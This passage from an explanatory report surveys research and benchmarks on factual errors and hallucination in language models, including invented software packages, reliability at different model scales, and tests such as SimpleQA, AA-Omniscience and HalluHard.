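The type of error varied by task. When the Llama models gave the wrong college for a US senator, C4 often contained the right one, which makes these type A errors. Calderon and colleagues later found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. The senator errors fit that finding, but they don't show whether the Llama models had stored the correct colleges.

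The researchers sampled 100 invented accounts of the impossible meetings from each of OLMo, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and checked whether any document mentioned both people. Hardly any did, so the models had probably not copied the accounts.

Many of the invented software packages, by contrast, did appear in the text, which makes them type B errors. C4 contained 31 of the 61 names that Llama 2 70B invented and 21 of the 29 that Llama 3 70B invented. Some were files from one programmer's project, and others were functions inside a real package or packages that no longer exist, so a model could have learned these names from working code.

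Some of these names were not errors. The published examples for Llama 2 include `rest_framework`, which is the correct name in code for a web toolkit. The package index lists the toolkit as `djangorestframework`, so the automatic check counted `rest_framework` as an error. Other examples, such as `my_class` and `your_module`, look like placeholders for the user to replace. With only 29 to 61 names per Llama model, a few such cases could noticeably change the percentages, so the rise in type B errors from Llama 2 to Llama 3 is weak evidence of a real change.

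Errors in summaries need a separate explanation because the facts are in the prompt. The researchers read 100 unsupported statements from the better models' summaries. In 83% of them, the model had garbled something in the text, often by naming the wrong person or action. In the other 17%, it had added a fact from outside the text. More training text about the subject would not obviously prevent the first kind of mistake.

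### Fewer avoided questions and more wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues argued in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024) that later models became less reliable even as they got more answers right. They compared 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, twelve from the open BLOOM family and ten from Meta. The Meta models were the four sizes of LLaMA 1, and three sizes of Llama 2 in base and chat versions.

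The models did five kinds of task: adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another city, answering science questions, and transforming text, for example by putting a patient's medicines in alphabetical order. Each question came in 15 wordings. A program classified about 4.2 million responses as correct, incorrect or "avoidant", meaning the response did not answer the question. The researchers also asked people how hard the questions looked and used their ratings to rank the questions by difficulty.

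Bigger models and those with chat or instruction training gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, but wrong answers replaced much of that avoidance. Avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, a fine-tuned successor, and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The Meta models showed the same change to a lesser degree.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated a rate equivalent to the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, counting avoidant responses as abstentions, and found that it rose considerably with scale. Models did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones. Even on the easiest questions, no Meta model reached 60% correct after scores on the science questions were adjusted for lucky guesses.

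However, most of what counted as avoidance in the base models was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so the avoidance figures do not show that early models were more cautious. Much of the apparent loss of caution after chat training is an improvement in following instructions. For example, a base model asked for the largest city near Altea in Spain might continue with another question about Spain, which would count as avoidance. If the model names a wrong city after chat training, its hallucination rate rises, although the base model could not give the right answer either and never output anything like "I don't know".

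Zhou and colleagues found that chat models more often avoided a question by saying they didn't know. They called this a positive trend, but reported that it was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

Their argument is more convincing as a warning about how users judge answers. Users are more likely to believe a wrong city name than a rambling reply. In a second study, people marked model responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, and they often accepted wrong answers even to questions they could recognise as difficult. They judged responses reliably only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check.

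Other researchers objected that the models were out of date. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Pablo Haya of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that Nature had received the paper in June 2023 and published it more than a year later. He tried some of the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and found that it did significantly better where GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or sums. Of the five tasks, only the city and science questions depend much on stored facts.

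Zhou and colleagues replied with dozens of examples in which o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B still made similar mistakes. They called these examples anecdotal. The examples show that the failures persisted, but not whether they had become rarer.

### Whether bigger models get worse as an answer goes on

In their 2023 biography tests, Min and colleagues found that accuracy falls towards the end of an answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that it falls faster in bigger models and that they are therefore less reliable. The study compares sizes more than generations, covering six sizes of Qwen3, two of OLMo 3 and three small Llama models from the 3.1 and 3.2 releases. The models wrote biographies and answered open questions from the LongFact++ set, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim.

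Chakrabarti estimated the error rate at the start of an answer and then the "degradation", which is the relative rise by the end. If *s* is the error rate at the start and *d* is the degradation, the error rate at the end is

*e* = *s* × (1 + *d*).

For Qwen3 32B's biographies, *s* is 13.8% and *d* is 229.6%, so *e* is about 45%. For the 0.6B model, *s* is 97.0% and *d* is 1.6%, so *e* is about 99%. The small model has the better degradation score because it was wrong about almost everything from the first sentence. The table gives the results for several models, in percent.

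| Model | Biographies, start | Biographies, end | LongFact++, start | LongFact++, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 97 | 99 | 63 | 72 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67 | 92 | 27 | 49 |
| Qwen3 14B | 16 | 36 | 19 | 34 |
| Qwen3 32B | 14 | 45 | 11 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69 | 94 | 51 | 64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36 | 54 | 35 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 29 | 26 | 46 |

Bigger models nearly always have lower error rates at both the start and the end. The one exception in the table is Qwen3 32B, which has a higher error rate than the 14B model at the end of its biographies. These results therefore don't support the paper's claim that "bigger language models are less reliable". The order is less regular on a third, smaller set, drawn from subjects that people had asked chatbots about. The 32B model ended with an error rate of about 85%, compared with 70% for the 14B model and 92% for the smallest model.

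The headline 39-fold growth in degradation also comes largely from dividing by a small number. It compares a relative rise of 5.8% for Qwen3 1.7B with one of 229.6% for the 32B model. In percentage points, the rises are about 5 and 32, a sixfold difference. A model that starts with 90% errors can't get much worse, so this measure is almost guaranteed to grow somewhat as models improve.

Some evidence supports a narrower version of the claim. Chakrabarti also reports the change in log-odds from the start of an answer to the end, a measure that a high starting error rate distorts less. On LongFact++, this change rises from 0.40 to 1.14 between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, and from 0.54 to 0.90 between the Llama models. The biographies don't show this pattern. On them, the 1B model has the steepest decline of the Llama models, at 1.89, compared with 1.23 for the 8B model.

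The paper also reports that one false claim makes the next more likely, and that this effect grows with model size. In answers that contained both true and false claims, Qwen3 0.6B made a false claim 80% of the time after another false one and 74% of the time after a true one. For the 8B model, the figures were 50% and 29%. The ratio of the two rates rose from 1.08 to 1.71, although the bigger model was less likely to make an error in either case. Part of the link may come from the subject, because an answer can move from a well-known part of someone's life to an obscure one.

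In the study, a claim's position means how far through an answer it comes, whatever the answer's length, so these results don't directly show that longer answers are less accurate. Testing that would require asking the same model for short and long answers about the same subjects.

### Invented software packages in 2024 and 2026

Researchers can check errors in code more objectively, because public registries list the packages that exist. These errors are also a security risk. If models keep recommending a package that does not exist, an attacker can register its name and fill the package with malware.

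In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested 16 models on requests for Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate among the commercial models, at 3.59%. The open models included Meta's Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 with further training on code.

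*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, April 2026) tested five newer models on the same prompts, almost 40,000 for each model. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Invented packages, share of mentions | Responses with an invented package | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
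| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

All five fall between the best model of 2024 and that year's commercial average. The leading models had improved at programming over two years but still made this mistake about as often. GPT-5.4-mini comes last by one measure and first by another, mainly because almost a third of its responses contained no usable code. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, so it might do better at its normal settings.

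The comparison may make the newer models look better than they are. Churilov first published rates of 4.62–6.10% for these models, averaging about 5.6%, and lowered them in November 2026 after checking every name in the same responses against the live registries. The largest correction was for names like `rest_framework`, which are right in code but differ from the name in the registry and had been counted as errors. Nobody has rechecked the 2024 responses this way. If they contained similar false alarms, the true rates for 2024 were lower than published. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would tend to lower their error rates.

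The change looks much bigger for open-weight models, from an average of 21.7% in 2024 to 4.80% for DeepSeek V3.2. But this compares one leading model with a group average, and Churilov limits the conclusion to the most capable models. Small models still often invent packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named at their ordinary settings. A 1.5B Qwen model invented nearly half of the packages it named (48,330 of 100,896). The overall rate rises from 24.7% to 32.3% if the checker also counts modules that come with Python as invented.

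The five 2026 models had 104 invented package names in common, and 54 of these were one character away from the name of a real package. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously belonged to malware that the registries removed.

### Small models and unanswerable questions

Churilov's comparison covers leading models, but many people run an open-weight model of around 8B parameters on their own computer. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with up to 24 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and several newer ones. The test has 867 answerable questions from public collections, such as where Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, and 213 unanswerable ones. Most of the unanswerable questions are about invented things, such as the artist who painted a mural for the "Alderport civic hall" in 2006. The others leave out information needed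 to answer them.

The prompt explicitly allowed the models to decline to answer. The table gives the results for four of them, in percent. The last column is the hallucination rate on the real questions, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Real questions right | Real questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined | Hallucination rate, real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41 | 0.1 | 11 | over 99 |
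| Qwen3 8B | 34 | 36 | 100 | 45 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48 | 6 | 92 | 89 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44 | 4 | 94 | 94 |

The newer models did far better than Llama 3 8B on unanswerable questions. Qwen3.5 9B also answered more of the real questions correctly than Llama 3 8B did, so its caution did not come from a general habit of refusing. Qwen3 8B's caution partly did, since it declined every unanswerable question but also more than a third of the real ones.

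Much of the difference depends on the prompt, however. Meng and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt that began with an instruction to answer or explicitly abstain. With this prompt, Llama 3 8B declined 73% of the unanswerable questions instead of 11%, while its accuracy on the real ones fell from 41% to 37%. The standard prompt had instead included an instruction to abstain *only* when the answer was unknown or impossible to determine. The researchers did not try the shorter prompt on Qwen3.5 9B, so it is unclear how much of its lead would remain.

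Qwen3.5 9B was good at detecting questions about things that don't exist, but it usually didn't decline real questions that it couldn't answer. Of the 448 real questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 399.

The unanswerable questions may be easy to recognise from their wording. Meng and colleagues trained a basic text classifier on the wording of the development questions, without giving it any knowledge of the subjects. Given one unanswerable and one real question from the test, it ranked the unanswerable one as more suspicious 98% of the time. Its clues included words such as "observatory" and "festival". A language model could use the same clues, but they would not help it with an ordinary question about an obscure chemist.

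*PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about concepts that do not exist, reports that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B hallucinated substantially more often than smaller models from the same families, in some cases more often than the smallest. Further training on a subject had mixed effects. Google's Gemma 3 4B gave false answers about non-existent medical terms 90% of the time, and its medical version, MedGemma, did so 47% of the time, but specialised versions of Mistral did worse than the model they were based on.

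## How models of 2025 and 2026 are tested for factual reliability

By 2025, the leading models could answer many of the questions that GPT-4 could answer but Llama 2 could not. Testers have since written harder questions, and most of the new tests record whether a model declined to answer as well as whether it was right.

### Why testers needed new questions

A test stops being useful when the best models get nearly everything right. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. On LongFact, a set of open questions about well-documented subjects, only about 1% of the claims made by OpenAI's GPT-5 models were hallucinations, even without web search. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 got 95.1% right when it could reason first and search the web. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room for a higher score.

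Published test questions leak into training text, as happened with TruthfulQA. Newer tests limit this by keeping most questions private or by generating new ones. They also count abstentions separately from wrong answers, because scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing.

Testers often discard questions that current models find easy, which makes the remaining questions less typical. A high error rate on such a test is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model errs in everyday use. Scores from different periods can also be similar by coincidence. LLaMA 1 65B scored 39.9% on Natural Questions with 64 solved examples in the prompt, and GPT-5 scored 39% on AA-Omniscience, a test from November 2025. Natural Questions uses queries that ordinary people typed into Google, while AA-Omniscience covers details that only a specialist would be expected to know.

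### Short questions with one answer

OpenAI published SimpleQA in 2024. It has 4,326 questions, chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and each has a single answer that should not change over time. A judge model marks each response as right, wrong or not attempted. OpenAI combined the results in an "F-score", which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts *a* of *n* questions and gets *c* right, then

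*F* = 2*c*/(*n* + *a*).

This measure penalizes guessing only mildly, because a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above half the model's F-score. Of the two invented models from the start of this report, Model A, with 40 right, 50 wrong and 10 declined, gets an F-score of 42%, while Model B, with 20 right, 20 wrong and 60 declined, gets 29%. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones puts B ahead, with 0 against A's −10.

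Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, in 2025. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates and faulty reference answers and balancing the subjects. The best model at the benchmark's release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F-score of 55.6% without web search. Models working from memory were therefore still far from reliable on short questions, and the scores above 90% on the original SimpleQA depend on search.

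Meta's HalluLens, also from 2025, can generate new questions for each run. Fan and colleagues object to its use of Wikipedia as a stand-in for a model's training text. A model may have learned something different from another source, so a long answer that disagrees with Wikipedia could still match the training text.

### Two models that differ mainly in how often they decline

Llama 3.1 405B did well on HalluLens partly because it often declined. A comparison of two smaller models in another test comes close to isolating that effect. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, tested 25 models on subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each model answered ten sets of 150 questions, and the test worked as follows:

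1. A program picked a subject, such as the actor Robin Williams, and three facts about it, such as his occupation, place of birth and children.
2. The model had to write an overview of about 200 words that included those facts.
3. A small language model checked whether the answer was an abstention.
4. If it wasn't, a program compared its wording and meaning with a description of the subject from Wikipedia. An answer with too little resemblance counted as a hallucination about the whole subject.
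5. For the remaining answers, other models checked each of the three facts. A missing fact counted as wrong.

The table gives some of the results as percentages. The middle three columns are calculated from the published averages. "Recognised" means the answer resembled the Wikipedia description, and "facts right" is the share of all requested facts that the model supplied correctly.

| Model | Declined | Wrong subject | Recognised | Facts right | Published score |
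|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 18 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5 | 58.7 | 38.8 | 19 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4 | 25.4 | 68.2 | 47 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 37.9 | 6.8 | 55.4 | 40 | 52.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 23.5 | 75.9 | 53 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5 | 10.1 | 7.4 | 82.6 | 63 | 65.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B recognised the same share of subjects and supplied about the same share of facts. But Gemma described the wrong thing in 58.7% of its answers, nearly twice Llama's 30.0%, because Llama declined to answer far more often.

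This doesn't quite prove that the two models knew the same amount, since Llama may have declined some subjects it could have described. The comparison with Wikipedia is also rough, agreeing with human judgement 79% of the time, but scattered mistakes can't explain a gap of 29 points. The gap looks smaller in Robertson and colleagues' main table (43.6% versus 60.2%) because the table leaves abstentions out of the denominator.

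The published score gives one point for declining to answer and up to three for the facts, then adjusts for the difficulty of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B earned about 10 percentage points of its score by declining and Gemma less than one, which accounts for the whole difference between them. Llama 3.3 70B supplied more correct facts than Llama 3.1 405B, but the 405B model scored higher because it declined six times as often. Meta released the 70B model later, with newer post-training, so the difference in how often they declined may not be due to size. The test did not include Llama 4.

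A typical failure of the larger commercial models was a recognisable description with a faulty detail. About 40% of their checked answers had exactly one of the three facts wrong or missing. Such an answer is harder to catch than a biography of the wrong person.

### AA-Omniscience at its launch

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, built the test that now covers the most commercial models. The firm's paper, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrote or removed any that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. One question requires a model to give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

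The models had no web search and were instructed to say when they didn't know an answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A judge model graded each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question about coal coke, for example, "24.8" was correct and "25" was partly correct. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not fully correct, so partly correct answers lower it.

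The table shows four models at the launch in November 2025. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the first two columns, and so is every score in the last column except Claude's 4.8.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
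| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |

"Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but GPT-5 answered about half of all questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy but guessed much less, so it ranked first by correct answers minus wrong answers.

Llama 3.1 405B, then more than a year old, was among the models that gave fewer correct answers but also guessed less often. Its hallucination rate was 51%, one of the lowest in the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). When wrong answers were subtracted from correct ones, it scored higher than larger and newer open-weight models in the Kimi K2 family, although it trailed them on most general tests. This result is consistent with Meta's decision to train Llama 3 to decline to answer some questions.

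The test was slightly unfair to Llama 3.1 because its questions lean towards recent facts and the model's training text ended in December 2023. Jackson and colleagues consider the effect of such cut-offs minimal because fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information from 2025. But that figure leaves out questions that depend on information from 2024, which Llama 3.1 also lacks.

Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones also has a weakness, because a model that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for each wrong answer. Claude 4.1 Opus would then still lead the table above, but GPT-5 would move from below Claude 4.5 Haiku to well above it. How a model that answers more often ranks against one that declines more often thus depends on the penalty the tester chooses.

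### Scores in late 2026

Accuracy has risen quickly since then. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat Grok 4 by 14 points soon after the launch. Artificial Analysis later reported 57% for GPT-5.5 and, in a further set of results, 67% for Claude Fable 5.1.

GPT-5.5's results show how the hallucination rate can mislead. The model scored 20 on correct minus wrong, so it answered about 37% of questions wrong, compared with 49% for GPT-5, yet its hallucination rate was higher, at about 86% against 81%. It made fewer errors because it knew more, but when it didn't know the answer, it guessed at least as readily as GPT-5.

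In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. The firm removed questions that models had largely solved, leaving 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The table gives results for three of the leading models, mainly from the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other columns.

| Model and effort | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Correct minus wrong |
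|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 50% for Opus 5.5 in October and, in November, 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right than either Claude model, but it got only about one in twenty wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, Fable 5.1 is the better choice only when *k* is below about 0.5.

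The lowest hallucination rate on the new version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Argon is not among the three models with the best correct-minus-wrong scores, so its accuracy must be below 50%. A model can also have a very low rate with almost no knowledge. On the old version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, with only about a billion parameters.

Scores can be compared safely only if the model, its effort setting and the version of the test all match. Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the earlier version because the questions changed, although Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46 on correct minus wrong answers. The firm has also changed the model that marks the answers at least twice. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked them at launch, and in August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.6 Luna.

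So far, developers don't seem to have trained their models on the test questions that the firm has published. If they had, the models should score higher on the public questions than on the private ones, but the average difference across 86 models was only 0.2 points.

Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Kalai and colleagues had argued that the best-known tests should penalise wrong answers, and the index partly does so. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Answering one of the declined questions would raise its index score, on average, only if it had a better than 78% chance of being right.

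### Muse Spark and recent open-weight models

Meta's models changed a great deal in 2026, mostly in how often they declined to answer. The table shows how the first three versions of Muse Spark scored on the old version of AA-Omniscience.

| Version | Release | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | about 44% | 73% | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 41% | 38% | 18 |
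| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 38% | 28% | 22 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) describes accuracy as roughly flat for version 1.1 and attributes the improvement to the model declining to answer more often. The 44% for the first version, which is calculated from its other two scores, suggests a small decline. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the same explanation for version 1.2, which attempted only 67% of the questions. Over four months, wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to about 16%, while right answers fell by about 6 percentage points.

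Version 1.3 continued the trend in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy fell by another one to three points, depending on the effort setting, because it declined to answer more often. Meta seems to have accepted slightly fewer correct answers in return for far fewer false ones. Gekhman and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off when they trained a model to say "I don't know". Other developers have improved their scores differently. Grok 4.5 scored higher than its predecessor by answering more questions correctly, although its hallucination rate rose.

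Recent open-weight models differ just as widely. An anonymous Hacker News commenter quoted AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2. The comment is weak evidence, but its 86% figure for GPT-5.5 matches the one calculated above from Artificial Analysis's own scores. If the 94% figure is right, DeepSeek V4 Pro rarely declined to answer when it did not know the answer, even though it has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twenty times as many as Llama 2 70B.

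### Conversations in which every claim needs a source

Each question in AA-Omniscience is answered with a name or a number. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test longer answers in conversations, where an early mistake can affect what follows. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question describes an assault trial and asks whether a witness may testify about what the accused had said the night before.

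After the tested model answers, another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation. It does this twice, so every conversation has three answers. Each prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

Outside programming, a judge system samples five claims from each answer, looks up the cited source and reads its full text, including PDF files where necessary. It checks whether the source exists and is cited correctly, and whether it supports the claim. The test counts a claim that fails either check as a hallucination, even if the claim is true but attached to the wrong paper. In programming, a whole answer fails if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The table gives the hallucination rates in percent.

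| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
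| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76.8 | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
| GLM-4.7, reasoning | 77.1 | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 59.2 |
| Kimi K2, reasoning | 80.1 | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 |

The last three are open-weight models, and they did worse than the leading commercial ones. Fan and colleagues did not test any Meta model.

The rates without search are alarming, but the task is close to unreasonable because it requires a model to recall which paper or guideline supports each detail. Models have been bad at recalling references since the legal tests of 2023. A user who asked the same questions without demanding citations would probably get a smaller share of false statements.

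Small gaps between models may also be due to the judge. On about 120 claims from answers about research, the judge agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right, but only 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question.

On tasks that required citations, errors built up during the conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, probably because the model treats its own earlier text as evidence. In programming, the error rate fell from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations often narrowed to fixing one function, which left less to invent.

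Reasoning before answering helped some models. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% at high effort, though it was higher at medium effort than at low. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning version did no better than its ordinary one. More reasoning also produced longer answers with more references, which gave the model more chances to be wrong.

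Fan and colleagues ran a separate test of 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but obscure. Models declined to answer much more often when the item was invented, and tended to give wrong answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that the training text mentions an obscure painting often enough to prompt a guess but too rarely to support a right answer. Meng and colleagues found the same imbalance in Qwen3.5 9B. Tests built on made-up entities, including part of HalluLens, may therefore overstate how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

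### How web search changes the errors

Web search reduced the average hallucination rate in HalluHard by about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 30 for Claude Opus 4.5. However, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law with search than without it, and Opus did slightly worse on programming.

The results for research questions show which errors disappeared. In the table, "bad reference" is the share of claims with a missing or wrong source. "Unsupported by a real source" is the share that cited a source correctly but misreported its contents. It equals the overall rate minus the bad-reference rate.

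| Model | Bad reference | Unsupported by a real source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models, since a model that has just found a page can copy its title and address. But it barely reduced how often GPT-5.2 cited real sources that didn't support its claims. Nearly half of its claims still had this problem with search.

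One reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model may then have read only a summary and filled in the details itself. Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which probably explains part of the difference between them.

The remaining errors are harder for a reader to spot. Anyone can discover that a paper is invented by searching for its title, as the lawyer's opponents could with the fictional ChatGPT citations. But a reader has to read a real paper to discover that it doesn't contain the claimed result. The two annotators needed around 10 hours for ten answers.

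Search also changes what a test measures. A closed-book score, like those Meta published for LLaMA 1, depends on what the model stored in its parameters and can recall. With search, the score depends on whether the model looks for the right thing, whether the search engine finds it, and whether the model reports it faithfully. GPT-5's 95.1% on SimpleQA therefore doesn't show that it remembers far more than LLaMA 1 did, though it very probably does. HalluHard's rates are even harder to compare with LLaMA 1's scores, because they count unsupported claims in long answers, while LLaMA 1's scores count short answers that match a list of accepted ones.

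Memory still matters when a model can search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand a question before it can search for the answer. For example, a user who asks about "MCP" in a programming context means the Model Context Protocol, and a model that hasn't learned the term may look up something else.

### Chatbots as the public uses them

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots on questions that matter to the public. In an earlier trial, chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims, according to the charity's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. Full Fact then set up a regular test in 2026, and *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives the first results.

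Its staff put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For the first report, fact-checkers marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were simple and factual, while others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The fact-checkers judged whether the answers were accurate, current, consistent from day to day and balanced on matters important to democracy, and how open they were about sources and uncertainty.

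The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. Often their mistake was to present an old policy or figure as current, or to give a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A person who relied on such an answer could misjudge what they were entitled to. The American election officials who tested five models in 2024 found a similar problem with rules that vary by state.

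The main advantage of Full Fact's test is that it repeats the same questions daily. AA-Omniscience asks a model each question only once, so it can't show whether a user would get a different answer on another day. Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a chatbot that stopped giving a coherent answer. But repetition does not make the 22 questions more representative, and a chatbot that handles all of them well could still fail on other subjects.
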